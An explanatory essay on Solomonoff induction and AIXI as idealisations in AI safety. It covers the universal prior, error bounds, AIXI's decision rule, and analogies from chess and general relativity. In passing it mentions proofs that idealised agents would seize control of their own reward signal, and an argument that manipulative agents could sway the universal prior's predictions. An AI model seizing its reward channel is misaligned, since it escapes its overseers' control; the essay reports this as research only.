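# Solomonoff induction as an idealisation in AI safety

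## What Solomonoff induction and AIXI are, and what they assume

Solomonoff induction is a mathematically defined method for predicting the next item in a sequence of data. It takes every computer program that could have produced the data, gives shorter programs more weight, and averages their predictions. Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, published the idea in 1964. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an ideal agent that predicts in much the same way and then picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run either exactly.

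Researchers in AI safety use both as idealisations, or simplified systems that they study in place of the real ones. AIXI's definition fits on one line, so people can prove things about it, whereas nobody can write down a complete mathematical account of how a modern AI system learns and decides. Arbital's *AIXI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, compares the agent to the perfect rolling sphere in a physics exercise, which is unrealistic but which a student has to be able to picture before harder cases make sense. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) is a recent example of the ideal in use. It starts from the same definitions that textbooks have used for decades, and most of the work behind it took place at Timaeus, an AI safety research group.

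### Sequences, hypotheses and programs

In sequence prediction, a predictor receives a string of symbols, usually bits (0 or 1), one at a time. Before each new symbol, it assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next.

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, held that almost every problem of induction (reasoning from what one has seen to what one has not) takes this form once the sequence is long enough to hold all the relevant information. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an introductory dialogue, uses the example of a robot with a camera that records sixty frames per second. Each frame has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels at 32 bits each, or about 66 million bits. Whether the sun will rise tomorrow becomes a question about which frames the camera will record in the morning. A large part of the appeal is that nobody has to sort the world into neat facts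 beforehand.

The predictor learns by Bayesian updating. It keeps a list of hypotheses, each with a weight, and each hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible next symbol. When a symbol arrives, the predictor multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the symbol, so hypotheses that assigned it a higher probability gain weight relative to the others. The predictor's forecast is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by their current weights.

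Anyone using Bayes' rule must choose which hypotheses to consider and how much weight to give each before seeing any data. Those starting weights are called the prior. Solomonoff proposed including every computable hypothesis and basing its weight on the length of the program that computes it.

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and the choice of universal machine determines that language. A universal machine is a computer that can imitate any other computer when given a description of it. There are infinitely many universal machines, and a program that is short on one may be long on another. The choice of machine matters more for AIXI than for prediction.

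The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the chosen universal machine output that object. A million alternating bits have a low K, because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a K of about a million, because no program that prints them is likely to be much shorter than one that lists every flip. For a probability distribution μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ's probabilities. The quantity is named after Kolmogorov, but an obituary, *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, credits Solomonoff with introducing it as an auxiliary step towards his prior.

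Only the length of the program counts, not its running time or memory use. The Arbital dialogue illustrates this with an old dispute in astronomy. Some people used Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simpler explanations, to argue against the suggestion that certain hazy patches in the sky were distant galaxies, because there would then be so many more stars. The objection fails if simplicity is measured by K, because a program that already describes stars needs hardly any extra code to produce many more. A part can also be more complex than the whole. For example, a few lines of code can print every possible book, but a program that prints one particular book must in effect contain it.

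### The universal prior

Solomonoff's weighting, the universal prior M, has a simple physical picture. Flip a fair coin again and again, and feed the results to a universal machine as its program. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x. As a formula,

M(x) = Σ_p 2^(−ℓ(p))

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits and the sum runs over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x. A program is minimal for x if removing its last bit would stop the output from beginning with x. Without that condition the sum would count the same program over and over, each time with different junk on the end. The term 2^(−ℓ(p)) is just the chance that ℓ(p) coin flips spell out p, so every extra bit halves a program's contribution.

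M is a semi-measure, so its probabilities can sum to less than one, because some programs print x and then never print anything more. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff corrects this by rescaling the probabilities of the two possible continuations at each step so that they sum to one. The predicted probability of a 1 after x is M(x1) divided by M(x), rescaled if desired.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) also gives an equivalent definition of the universal prior as an ordinary Bayesian mixture over every computable hypothesis ν, including hypotheses that involve chance, with starting weight 2^(−K(ν)). Strictly, the class is a little wider and includes semi-measures that a program can approximate from below. The treatise presents this prior as following two old maxims. Epicurus advised people to keep every explanation that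 fits the observations, so no hypothesis has zero weight. Occam preferred the simplest explanation, so weight falls with complexity.

The weights only make sense if they add up to no more than one. If the strings 0, 1 and 01 were all valid programs, their weights of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would add up to 1.25. The usual fix, which Arbital's dialogue also uses, is to require that no valid program be the beginning of another.

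The two definitions agree up to a constant factor. The first uses only deterministic programs, but it can still represent a fair coin because the randomness comes from the input. For example, a program can consist of an instruction to copy out the bits that follow it, and then those bits. If the instruction takes 4 bits, the program for any given string of ten flips takes 14 bits and contributes 2⁻¹⁴ to the sum. This equals the weight of the coin hypothesis, 2⁻⁴, times the probability of those ten flips under a fair coin, 2⁻¹⁰.

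### A worked example with two hypotheses

Suppose that on some universal machine the hypothesis "repeat 01" takes 6 bits to write and "fair coin" takes 4. Their starting weights are 2⁻⁶ and 2⁻⁴, so the odds favour the coin 4 to 1. The observed data are then 0101010101.

The pattern hypothesis gave each of those ten bits probability 1, and its weight stays at 2⁻⁶. The coin hypothesis gave each bit probability 1/2, and its weight falls to 2⁻⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰ = 2⁻¹⁴. The odds are now 2⁸, or 256, to 1 in favour of the pattern. For the next bit, the pattern gives probability 1 to a 0 and the coin gives 1/2, and the average is (256 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 257, which is about 0.998. The change happens quickly, as one can see by stopping at earlier points:

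| Bits seen | Odds, pattern to coin | Probability that the next bit continues the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 to 1 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 16 to 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 256 to 1 | 0.998 |

If the eleventh bit were a 1, the weight of "repeat 01" would drop to zero and never recover. In the full universal prior, predictions would then depend on other programs that already had some weight, such as one that alternates for ten bits and then does something else.

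The standard measure of how much a predictor loses by starting out favouring the wrong hypothesis is log loss. It equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. Giving the actual outcome a probability of 1/2 loses one bit, giving it 1/4 loses two, and giving it 1 loses nothing. Probabilities of successive symbols multiply, so their logarithms add, and the total loss over a sequence is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the whole sequence.

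Any mixture that contains "repeat 01" with weight 2⁻⁶ gives the alternating sequence a probability of at least 2⁻⁶, however long the sequence gets. Its total loss is therefore at most 6 bits. The pattern hypothesis itself loses nothing, so 6 bits is also the most that the mixture can ever lose relative to it. (If the two hypotheses were the only ones in existence, the pattern's share of the starting weight would be a fifth, and the total would be only about 2.3 bits. The figure of 6 allows for all the other hypotheses that hold the remaining weight and may predict badly.)

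### The general bound on log loss

The same reasoning works for every hypothesis at once. Its basis is a property called dominance: for every hypothesis ν in the class and every string x,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x)

up to a constant factor that depends on how one sets up the definitions. In words, M always gives a sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that ν gives it. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states the inequality in this form. The coin-flipping picture shows why it holds. Take the shortest code that makes the universal machine behave as ν describes. Random input will begin with that code with probability 2^(−K(ν)). When it does, the rest of the input drives the machine as ν prescribes, and the output begins with x with probability ν(x). All other inputs can only add to M(x).

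Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + K(ν)

The left side is the total log loss of Solomonoff induction on x. The right side is the total log loss of ν plus K(ν), the length of ν's program. So Solomonoff induction's total log loss exceeds ν's by at most K(ν) bits on every sequence, whatever produced it. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the bound in the same terms and warns that a bad enough choice of universal machine can make it arbitrarily large.

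The bound on log loss also limits the number of wrong guesses when the sequence is deterministic and computable and the predictor always guesses the bit to which it gives the higher probability. Each wrong guess means that it gave the actual bit a probability of 1/2 or less, which adds at least one bit of log loss. The total loss is at most K bits, so there can be no more than about K wrong guesses. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), puts the maximum at K(x) for a sequence x.

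It is less clear how much the preference for simplicity contributes to the predictor's reliability. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026) shows in *Solomonoff Induction*, with a one-line proof, that a Bayesian mixture with any positive weights loses at most −log₂ w bits relative to a hypothesis of weight w. The predictor is reliable because it includes every computable hypothesis, and the preference for short programs only determines how large the bound is for each one. Arbital's dialogue adds that some preference of this kind is unavoidable, since a finite total weight spread over infinitely many hypotheses must shrink as they get more complicated. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* supports this particular weighting with a counting argument, which shows that errors of the order of K(μ) are unavoidable for most sources μ, so no rival could do much better in general. These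 results mean that Solomonoff induction learns fast if the world is simple and still learns eventually if it is merely computable, but they do not prove that the world is simple.

The bound on extra loss can be large. The dialogue treats a newborn baby's brain as a 75-megabyte program for predicting what its eyes will see. Relative to that program, Solomonoff induction can lose at most 75 megabytes' worth of bits, about 600 million, over a lifetime. Blaine, the enthusiast in the dialogue, infers that after one second of video the predictor would predict most of the next frame at least as well as the baby. That is plausible, but it goes beyond the theorem, which limits the total extra loss but not when it occurs.

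### Solomonoff's squared-error bound

In 1978 Solomonoff proved a second guarantee, one that compares the predictor with the truth. Suppose that a computable probability distribution μ really does generate the data. At each step, take the difference between the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to a 1 and the true probability according to μ, and square it. The expected sum of these squares, over all steps to infinity, is at most

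(ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

or about 0.35 for each bit of μ's shortest program, leaving aside a small constant. Since an infinite sum of this kind can only stay finite if its terms go to zero, the predictions converge to the true probabilities.

Hutter gives the derivation in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, again using dominance. The expected extra log loss relative to μ, measured in natural logarithms, is at most K(μ) ln 2. This loss is the sum of the expected relative entropies between the two predictions at each step. By a standard inequality, the squared difference at any step is at most half the relative entropy there. Adding up the steps gives the bound.

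Hutter's paper also bounds how many more mistakes Solomonoff induction makes on average than a predictor that knows μ from the start, when both guess each bit at random according to their probabilities. The excess is at most H + √(2EH), where E is the informed predictor's expected number of mistakes and H is about K(μ) ln 2. For example, if μ takes 1,000 bits to write and the source is noisy enough that the informed predictor makes a million mistakes on average, Solomonoff induction makes at most about 38,000 more. That is under 4 per cent more, and the percentage keeps shrinking as the sequence goes on.

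These bounds limit the total error but barely constrain the error on any single prediction. A finite sum can contain terms much bigger than 1/n if they are rare enough. Solomonoff's 2008 article therefore goes too far, read literally, when it concludes from the finite total that the errors on individual bits must shrink faster than 1/n. Rathmanner and Hutter state more carefully that, for deterministic sequences, the error falls below 1/t at all but a vanishing fraction of times t.

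They also show that the exceptions are real. After a run of n ones, the probability that M gives to a 0 is roughly 2^(−K(n)), and K(n) varies irregularly as n grows. A program that prints ones and then switches at position n has to specify n. Specifying 1,000,000 takes fewer bits than specifying 982,093, so M gives a 0 a higher probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093. These spikes are tiny, but a source may also change its behaviour altogether. Solomonoff's example is a system that has answered many questions about algebra and suddenly gets questions about linguistics. A source that covers both subjects has a much longer description, so the bound on total error is correspondingly larger, and a good record in algebra doesn't guarantee a good prediction on the first linguistics question.

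It is important for safety that the bound limits the predictor's total error but not how that error is spread across predictions. A bound of 1,000 bits allows fifty occasions on which the predictor gave odds of a million to one against what then happened, and these could come late or be the occasions that matter most.

### Must the world be computable?

The squared-error bound requires the true source to be among the hypotheses, an assumption called realisability. Most statistical methods assume that the source belongs to some small family, whereas Solomonoff induction assumes only that it is computable, which is about as weak as a realisability assumption can get. Rathmanner and Hutter think the assumption is harmless, on the grounds that every physical system we know of is computable. But Sterkenburg argues that relying on it commits one to the view that nature only ever produces computable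 processes, a view he finds hard to evaluate.

The dispute matters less than it might, because the log-loss bound holds without the assumption. Suppose a coin's bias is an uncomputable number. No program specifies the bias exactly, so the true source is not among the hypotheses. But a simple program can estimate the bias from the flips so far, and Solomonoff induction loses at most a few more bits than that program. More generally, Rathmanner and Hutter prove that if any computable predictor does well in an uncomputable environment, Solomonoff induction does too. The guarantee is only relative to computable predictors, so if they all do badly, Solomonoff induction may do badly too.

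The guarantee also requires unlimited computation. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, unlike the predictors it is compared with, so any predictor we could build will lack at least part of the guarantee.

### AIXI's rule for choosing actions

Unlike a predictor, an agent takes actions that change what it sees next. Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He started from the observation that decision theory already solves the agent's problem when the agent knows the probabilities that govern its environment, and he proposed replacing those probabilities with a universal prior when they are unknown.

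The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle k the agent outputs an action aₖ, and the environment sends back a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ, a number that the agent is to make as large as possible in total. A hypothesis is now a program q that takes actions as input and produces percepts as output. Up to notation, the rule that Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, presents as AIXI in one line is

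aₖ = argmax_aₖ Σ_eₖ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

where m is the last cycle that the agent cares about and q runs over the programs that would turn the actions a₁ to aₘ into the percepts e₁ to eₘ. It is easiest to read from the right.

- Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the universal prior with actions as an extra input. It adds up the weights of all the environments that fit a given course of events. Part of that course has already happened, so any program that disagrees with the agent's actual history drops out of the sum. This is where AIXI learns.
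- (rₖ + … + rₘ) is the total reward from now until the end. Other versions of AIXI have no fixed end and count distant rewards for less.
- Each Σ_e averages over the percepts that the environment might send, because the agent does not control them.
- Each max_a assumes that the agent will pick the best action at that later point, in the light of whatever it has seen by then. The plan can therefore include finding something out first and using it afterwards.
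- argmax at the front picks the first action of the best plan. The agent takes that action, receives a percept, and works out the whole expression again for the next cycle.

For AIXI, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, also assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the sets of actions and percepts are finite. Together with suitable discounting, these assumptions ensure that a best policy exists. The environment receives only the agent's actions as input and does not contain the machinery that does the agent's calculating.

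### Prediction has guarantees that action lacks

Hutter's 2000 paper argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, and names its uncomputability as the major drawback. In 2015, a paper by Leike and Hutter identified a separate problem that does not depend on computing power. The paper's abstract describes its results as "entirely negative" and concludes that they undermine all the existing optimality properties of AIXI.

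The guarantee about prediction still holds for AIXI in a restricted form. Much like Solomonoff induction, AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, with a small total number of errors. But it may not learn what would have followed from actions it does not take. A passive predictor does not have this problem, because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so a wrong belief eventually leads to prediction errors.

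A toy example (not from their paper) shows the mechanism. An agent has two levers and two hypotheses about them. Under both hypotheses, the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. Under the first, which has 90% of the weight, pulling the right lever once ends all reward forever. Under the second, every pull of the right lever gives a reward of 1. The agent expects an average reward per cycle of 0.1 from the right lever and 0.5 from the left, so it pulls the left. Both hypotheses predicted the 0.5 it receives, so their relative weights don't change. If the second hypothesis is true, the agent will miss out on half of the available reward for as long as it runs, even though it correctly predicts everything it sees.

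Leike and Hutter show that suitable choices of the universal machine can trap AIXI in this way in almost any fixed pattern of behaviour, as long as the pattern keeps yielding tolerable reward. They also cite an earlier proof by Laurent Orseau that AIXI does not eventually act optimally in every computable environment. Adding a drive to explore can alleviate the problem, but an agent that tries everything will also try things it cannot undo. Strong theorems exist for ideal predictors but mostly not for ideal agents, so when someone appeals to "the ideal reasoner" in an argument about AI, it helps to ask which of the two the argument needs.

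### What the ideal models and what it omits

Some of the omissions follow directly from the definitions. A program that needs a billion years to run has the same weight as one of equal length that finishes at once. The ideal never has to guess the result of a long calculation, as a mathematician guesses whether an unproved theorem is true. The omission of how a system comes to have its goals is easier to overlook. AIXI maximises reward because it is defined to. Developers of present-day AI systems adjust a large set of numbers until the system's outputs score well in training, and AIXI's definition doesn't help answer the open question of what the resulting system will pursue, if anything.

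| Feature of a capable AI system | In the ideal? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from data | Yes | Bayesian updating on the entire history |
| Breadth of hypotheses | Yes | Every computable explanation has some weight from the start |
| Preference for simplicity | Yes | Each extra bit of program length halves the weight |
| Planning | In AIXI only | Search through all courses of action up to the horizon |
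| Cost of computation | No | Time and memory are free |
| Uncertainty about calculations | No | The ideal has the results of all its calculations at once |
| The agent's own body and code | No | The agent stands outside its environment and exchanges symbols with it |
| How a trained system comes by its goals | No | The definition of AIXI fixes the goal as total reward |

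## Arguments from chess and general relativity for studying a predictor that cannot be built

Solomonoff induction needs unlimited time and memory, so no real computer can run it. AI safety researchers usually defend studying it by arguing that it helps to know how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power before trying to solve it with an ordinary machine. They call this approach unbounded analysis, and their standard example is chess.

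### Poe and Shannon on chess-playing machines

In the 1830s, American audiences paid to watch the Mechanical Turk, a cabinet of gears with a turbaned figure that seemed to play chess by itself. A human player was hiding inside. Edgar Allan Poe argued this in an 1836 essay, partly from the look of the cabinet and partly because he thought no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears can do arithmetic, as in Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine, because each step follows necessarily from the one before. He thought a mind must be choosing the Turk's moves, since no move in chess follows necessarily from the position and the opponent may do anything.

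In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a machine that escapes Poe's argument. It could in principle play perfectly by listing every legal move, every reply to each, and so on to the end of every possible game. It would then work backwards from the wins, draws and losses, assuming that each player always picks their best move. Every step is as mechanical as long division, and the list is finite because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

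The list is also too long to check. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰. Shannon estimated that a machine checking one line of play per microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though the correct figure is nearer 10¹⁰⁶. He therefore proposed looking only a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a rough formula that gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for things like freedom of movement. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 47 years later, using much faster hardware and new ideas such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move.

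The AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this history to defend the study of Solomonoff induction in *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), a repost of a dialogue from Arbital. Blaine, one of the speakers, concedes that Shannon's perfect method was 47 years away from a winning program. But Poe was much further away, because he didn't know what kind of work a chess-playing machine would have to do. On this view, someone who can't describe a solution even for a computer of unlimited power is still confused about the problem. Solomonoff induction is supposed to be such a solution for prediction, as the complete list of games was for chess.

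*Unbounded analysis*, an article about the method, recommends trying to write a program to test whether one understands a problem. In its example, a philosopher writes a learned paper about the "ideal goodness" of a chess move and represents it with a Greek letter. The philosopher notices only when trying to write the program that nobody has specified how to compute the letter's value. AIXI passes this test because a short program would implement it on a sufficiently powerful imaginary computer. The article calls Hutter's proposal of AIXI a watershed for this reason, and because it let people point to a fully specified agent whose goals were not those of its makers.

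The article acknowledges that some mistakes go unnoticed for longer because nobody can run the code, and that it is easy to assume away the difficulty one set out to study. For example, an agent deciding whether to build a successor could use unlimited computing power to simulate the successor exactly and check everything it would do. But an agent has to be larger than any agent it simulates exactly, so it could only ever approve successors weaker than itself. The simulation removes the hard part of the problem, which was how to trust a successor whose actions one cannot predict in detail. According to the article, one warning sign of this mistake is that the paper was too easy to write.

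The history of chess machines only partly supports the argument. Shannon's paper also describes a device, built by Leonardo Torres y Quevedo in 1914, that could force checkmate with a king and rook against a king. It followed explicit rules, and Torres y Quevedo needed no theory of perfect play to design it. So a practical solution can come before the theory, at least for a small part of a problem. Shannon also criticised Poe for a different reason than Yudkowsky did. He objected to Poe's assumption that a machine that always wins is no harder to build than one that sometimes wins, which led Poe to take the Turk's occasional defeats as evidence of a human operator.

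A commenter on the dialogue, John Maxwell, doubts that chess is typical. An unlimited computer could sort a list by trying every possible order until it found the sorted one. For 20 items that means up to 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, whereas ordinary sorting methods work quite differently and need fewer than a hundred comparisons. Another commenter replied that even the wasteful method is a big advance on not knowing what sorting is. Both points seem right. An unbounded solution defines success, and in chess it also provided a template for the practical method, since Shannon's program was the perfect one with its search cut short. The analogy doesn't settle whether Solomonoff induction provides a template too. Solomonoff induction is also a less secure definition of success, because its best prediction depends on the choice of universal machine, whereas everyone agrees on what perfect chess is.

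### Cutting the predictor down to size

A reader who posts as gjm objected that Shannon had done more than describe an impossible machine, because his method still works when scaled down. A program that searches two or three moves ahead plays poorly but can beat some beginners, and one could in principle build it from Babbage's gears, which is enough to refute Poe. gjm argued that a version of Solomonoff induction small enough to run would do nothing useful, and that a useful version would not finish even if the whole observable universe were a computer.

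Fewer than 40 characters of ordinary text take up 300 bits, yet there are about 10⁹⁰ strings of that length, compared with an estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Trying all programs of even that length is infeasible, and few interesting models of the world fit into 40 characters.

One reply to gjm cited the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, where people look up the first few terms of a sequence to find the rule behind it, as a useful cut-down Solomonoff predictor. But its usefulness comes from the mathematicians who have spent decades filling it with interesting sequences, and who have in effect already done the search through programs. A better example is a program based on AIXI that learned to play Pac-Man and other simple games. Its designers restricted it to a narrow family of hypotheses that a computer can average over quickly. This shows that the ideal can inspire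 a working program, though the restriction gives up the breadth that makes the ideal interesting.

gjm's broader proposal was to count the stages between having no idea how to do something and being able to do it. One might first learn how to do it with infinite computing power, then with an absurdly large finite amount, then with a computer the size of the universe, then with several orders of magnitude more than we have, and finally with what we have. Each stage might be a comparable advance. Solomonoff induction takes us only to infinite computing power, whereas Shannon went most of the way to a working program in a single paper.

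Another commenter, acgt, thought the objection should be stronger. Perfect chess takes a vast but finite amount of computing, whereas Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so no finite amount is enough. Calculating M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs will eventually output x, but because of the halting problem, no program can determine for every program whether it will ever finish. Running more programs for longer brings the total closer to M(x). But a short program that has produced nothing so far may yet output x and add a great deal to the total, so one never knows how close it is, whereas a chess search ten moves deep gives definite results for those ten moves.

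gjm agreed that this makes it harder to call Solomonoff induction the one true way to reason, and added a further twist. In a world where somebody could build a machine that runs it, the predictor ought to consider explanations that involve such machines too, and those would again be beyond it. But gjm also pointed out that weaker versions avoid the problem. If slow programs count for less, the calculation does come with an error estimate, which shrinks as one computes for longer.

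A similar proposal appears in the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. It fixes a program length and a time limit, gives every program of that length equal weight, and ignores any that run too long. The resulting predictor is computable but extremely slow. Its total loss in bits exceeds that of any other predictor within the same limits by at most about the other predictor's complexity. The main guarantee of Solomonoff induction therefore has a finite counterpart, but it covers only predictors within those limits rather than all computable ones.

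This answers acgt better than it answers gjm. Computable predictors with the right kind of guarantee exist, so uncomputability is no reason to dismiss the theory, but these predictors need too much computation to run in practice. If Solomonoff induction is useful, it will be for clarifying what good prediction is or for exposing problems. The argument from chess gives little reason to expect a practical design from it. Sterkenburg is sceptical of even the looser claim that Solomonoff induction serves as a theoretical ideal for machine learning.

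Exploratory engineering, a term from the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, is the study of devices that nobody can build yet but that the known laws of physics allow. In 1959, for instance, the physicist Richard Feynman argued that physics permits writing all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin, and in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an even smaller area. In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) hold that the original AIXI doesn't count as exploratory engineering because it is uncomputable, but that its finite variants do. They add that the safety results they review, such as proofs that certain agents would seize control of their own reward signal, don't depend on infinite computation.

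They don't claim that anyone will build AI this way. They compare the work to Butler Lampson's 1973 theoretical study of the "confinement problem" in computer security, which drew attention to a problem that later researchers could address. That is a sensible standard, but their examples are all successes, so they provide little evidence about how often work of this kind fails to produce anything useful.

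### What a singularity is

Another argument is based on an analogy with the singularities of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Physicists learned a lot about the theory by studying cases so extreme that it seems to break down. AI researchers might learn about prediction in the same way, by studying a predictor more powerful than any that could be built.

In general relativity, gravity is the curvature of spacetime, which is space and time combined into one four-dimensional whole. Matter curves spacetime, and freely falling objects follow the straightest paths available. The equations are hard to solve, so physicists usually start with simplified cases. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published the solution for a single, perfectly round mass in an otherwise empty universe. If all of the mass lies within a certain radius, about three kilometres for the mass of the Sun, it forms a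 black hole, and nothing that crosses this boundary can get out, including light. Further in, the difference in gravity between an object's near and far ends stretches it. This stretching grows as 1/r³, where r is the distance from the centre, so it has no limit as r approaches zero.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes*, the default definition calls a spacetime singular if it contains a path that stops after a finite time and cannot be extended. For example, someone who falls into a non-rotating black hole of four million solar masses, roughly the mass of the one at the centre of our galaxy, has about a minute left on their own watch, whatever they do. After that, general relativity contains no further moments for them. Physicists have found no definition based on something becoming infinite that works in general.

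For decades it was unclear whether real stars could produce singularities. If a perfectly round star collapsed, all its matter would head for the same point, but real stars are lumpy, and many physicists thought the pieces might miss each other and fly apart again. In 1965 Roger Penrose proved that singularities can form without any symmetry. His theorem assumes that there is a "trapped surface", a closed surface around the collapsing matter where gravity is so strong that even light sent outwards is squeezed into a shrinking area. It also assumes that energy is never negative, that space is infinite, and that the state of space at one time determines what happens at all other times.

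Under these assumptions, if the light leaving the surface could travel far enough, gravity would focus all of it within a finite distance. The edge of the region that the light can reach would then close up into something finite, which is impossible in an infinite space of this kind. So at least one ray must end before it is focused. A few lumps in the star don't destroy a trapped surface, so the conclusion applies to realistic collapses too. The theorem doesn't determine where the ray ends or what happens there.

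Meanwhile the idealised solutions turned out to describe real objects. In 1963 Roy Kerr found the solution for a rotating black hole. Like Schwarzschild's, it describes a single object in an otherwise empty universe. But the theory also implies that a disturbed black hole loses its irregularities by emitting gravitational waves and settles towards Kerr's solution, which is defined by only mass and spin. In 2015 the LIGO detectors recorded gravitational waves from two merging black holes, and the waves matched the theory. Physicists therefore know why this simplified solution works for real black holes, which become more like it over time.

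Most physicists trust the singularity itself less. Azhar and Namjoo (2021) write in *Spacetime singularities and a novel formulation of indeterminism* that singularities are commonly seen as a sign that the theory breaks down. General relativity leaves out quantum physics, which ought to matter when a star's worth of matter occupies almost no space, and the theory cannot predict what happens after a path ends. The encyclopedia also mentions physicists and philosophers who instead accept singularities as a strange but consistent feature of the world. *Struggles with the Continuum* links the infinities to the theory's most dramatic successes, black holes and the Big Bang, and suggests that general relativity can accommodate them.

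### Learning what a theory implies and finding where it breaks

Physicists have used these extreme cases both to learn what general relativity implies and to find where it breaks down. The theory implies that black holes exist, a prediction that is only as credible as the theory is under those conditions. It breaks down at the singularity inside a black hole, which suggests that a theory of quantum gravity is needed.

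Work on Solomonoff induction includes both implications of the idealisation and places where it breaks down. The bounds on its errors and the argument that manipulative agents could come to influence its predictions both follow from giving every program a weight that depends on its length. One breakdown is that Solomonoff induction considers only computable explanations but is not itself computable, so if a world did contain such a predictor, the predictor could not include that world among its hypotheses. AIXI has a related problem because it treats itself as outside its environment. Even if nobody ever builds AIXI, one can conclude from this problem that a theory of agents that are part of the world is missing.

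A breakdown may, however, be due to the idealisation rather than the theory behind it. Before 1965 physicists could suspect that singularities were due to the assumption of perfect symmetry. Penrose's theorem mattered because it showed that they form without that assumption. In AI the equivalent would be to take a problem found with unlimited computing power, impose a limit, and see whether the problem remains. Some problems change when this is done and may need a different solution. A predictor that gives every program a fixed time limit is itself computable, so uncomputability no longer keeps it out of its own hypotheses. But running all those programs takes it longer than the limit, so it would cut off its own program too.

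The obvious objection to the comparison is that general relativity, unlike AIXI, had passed tests in ordinary conditions before anyone relied on it in extreme ones. In 1915 the theory accounted for a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, 43 arcseconds per century, and in 1919 British astronomers confirmed that the Sun bends starlight.

One answer is that the early tests of general relativity relied on idealisation too. The standard calculation for the planets describes what a passage on ezyang's blog (2011) calls an "entirely fictional" universe, which is perfectly symmetrical and contains only a central singularity. This idealisation can still give excellent predictions about a solar system that has no singularity. But astronomers can also correct for what it leaves out. For example, they separately calculate and add the effect of the other planets' pull, which turns Mercury's orbit by about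 530 arcseconds per century, far more than the relativistic effect. Nobody has a comparable way of correcting a conclusion about AIXI for the effects of limited computing power.

Another answer is that general relativity could have been false, whereas Solomonoff induction is a mathematical definition, and theorems about it need no experiments. The further claim that some real or future AI system resembles it does need evidence. Some evidence exists, such as the game-playing program based on AIXI and the general success of preferring simple explanations, but it comes from cases far from the extremes where the disputed conclusions arise.

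The objection is therefore serious against using AIXI to predict what very capable AI will do. It has less force against using AIXI to find gaps in existing theory, because that can be done on paper. Even then, a track record helps. Physicists took singularities as a reason to look for quantum gravity because general relativity was too successful to give up, whereas someone with no prior confidence in AIXI could respond to its failures by choosing a different model.

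### When the infinite case misleads

Even a well-tested theory can mislead people who carry results over from an idealised case. *What is singular limit* (2020) gives an example from gravitational physics. Many calculations are for imaginary universes with a negative cosmological constant (a number describing the energy of empty space), but our universe has a positive one. Some physicists reason that a tiny negative value must be much like a tiny positive one. According to the post, this reasoning fails because the limit is singular, meaning that the behaviour changes abruptly there. Berry (2002), in *Singular Limits*, illustrates the idea with a maggot in an apple. The smaller the piece of maggot you find, the more you may have eaten, so by extrapolation finding no maggot should be the worst outcome. Berry adds that limits in physics are usually singular.

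In *Approximation and Idealization* (2012), the philosopher John Norton defines an approximation as an inexact description of the system one cares about. An idealisation is a different system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties describe the first one inexactly. For a stone falling through thin air, the statement "its speed is gt" is an approximation, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. A stone falling in a vacuum, where the speed is exactly gt, is an idealisation. If k, which represents air resistance in Norton's formula, is 0.01 per second, the error is about half a per cent after one second but 58 per cent after 100 seconds. Both the approximation and the idealisation are therefore good only for some purposes.

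An idealisation can always be turned into an approximation by keeping the description and dropping the imaginary system. Norton uses simple shapes to show that the reverse doesn't always work. He starts with a sphere of radius 1 and stretches it into a capsule, a cylinder with a half-sphere at each end. As the capsule gets longer, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 2. An infinitely long cylinder of radius 1 also has a ratio of 2, so it is a good idealisation of a long capsule.

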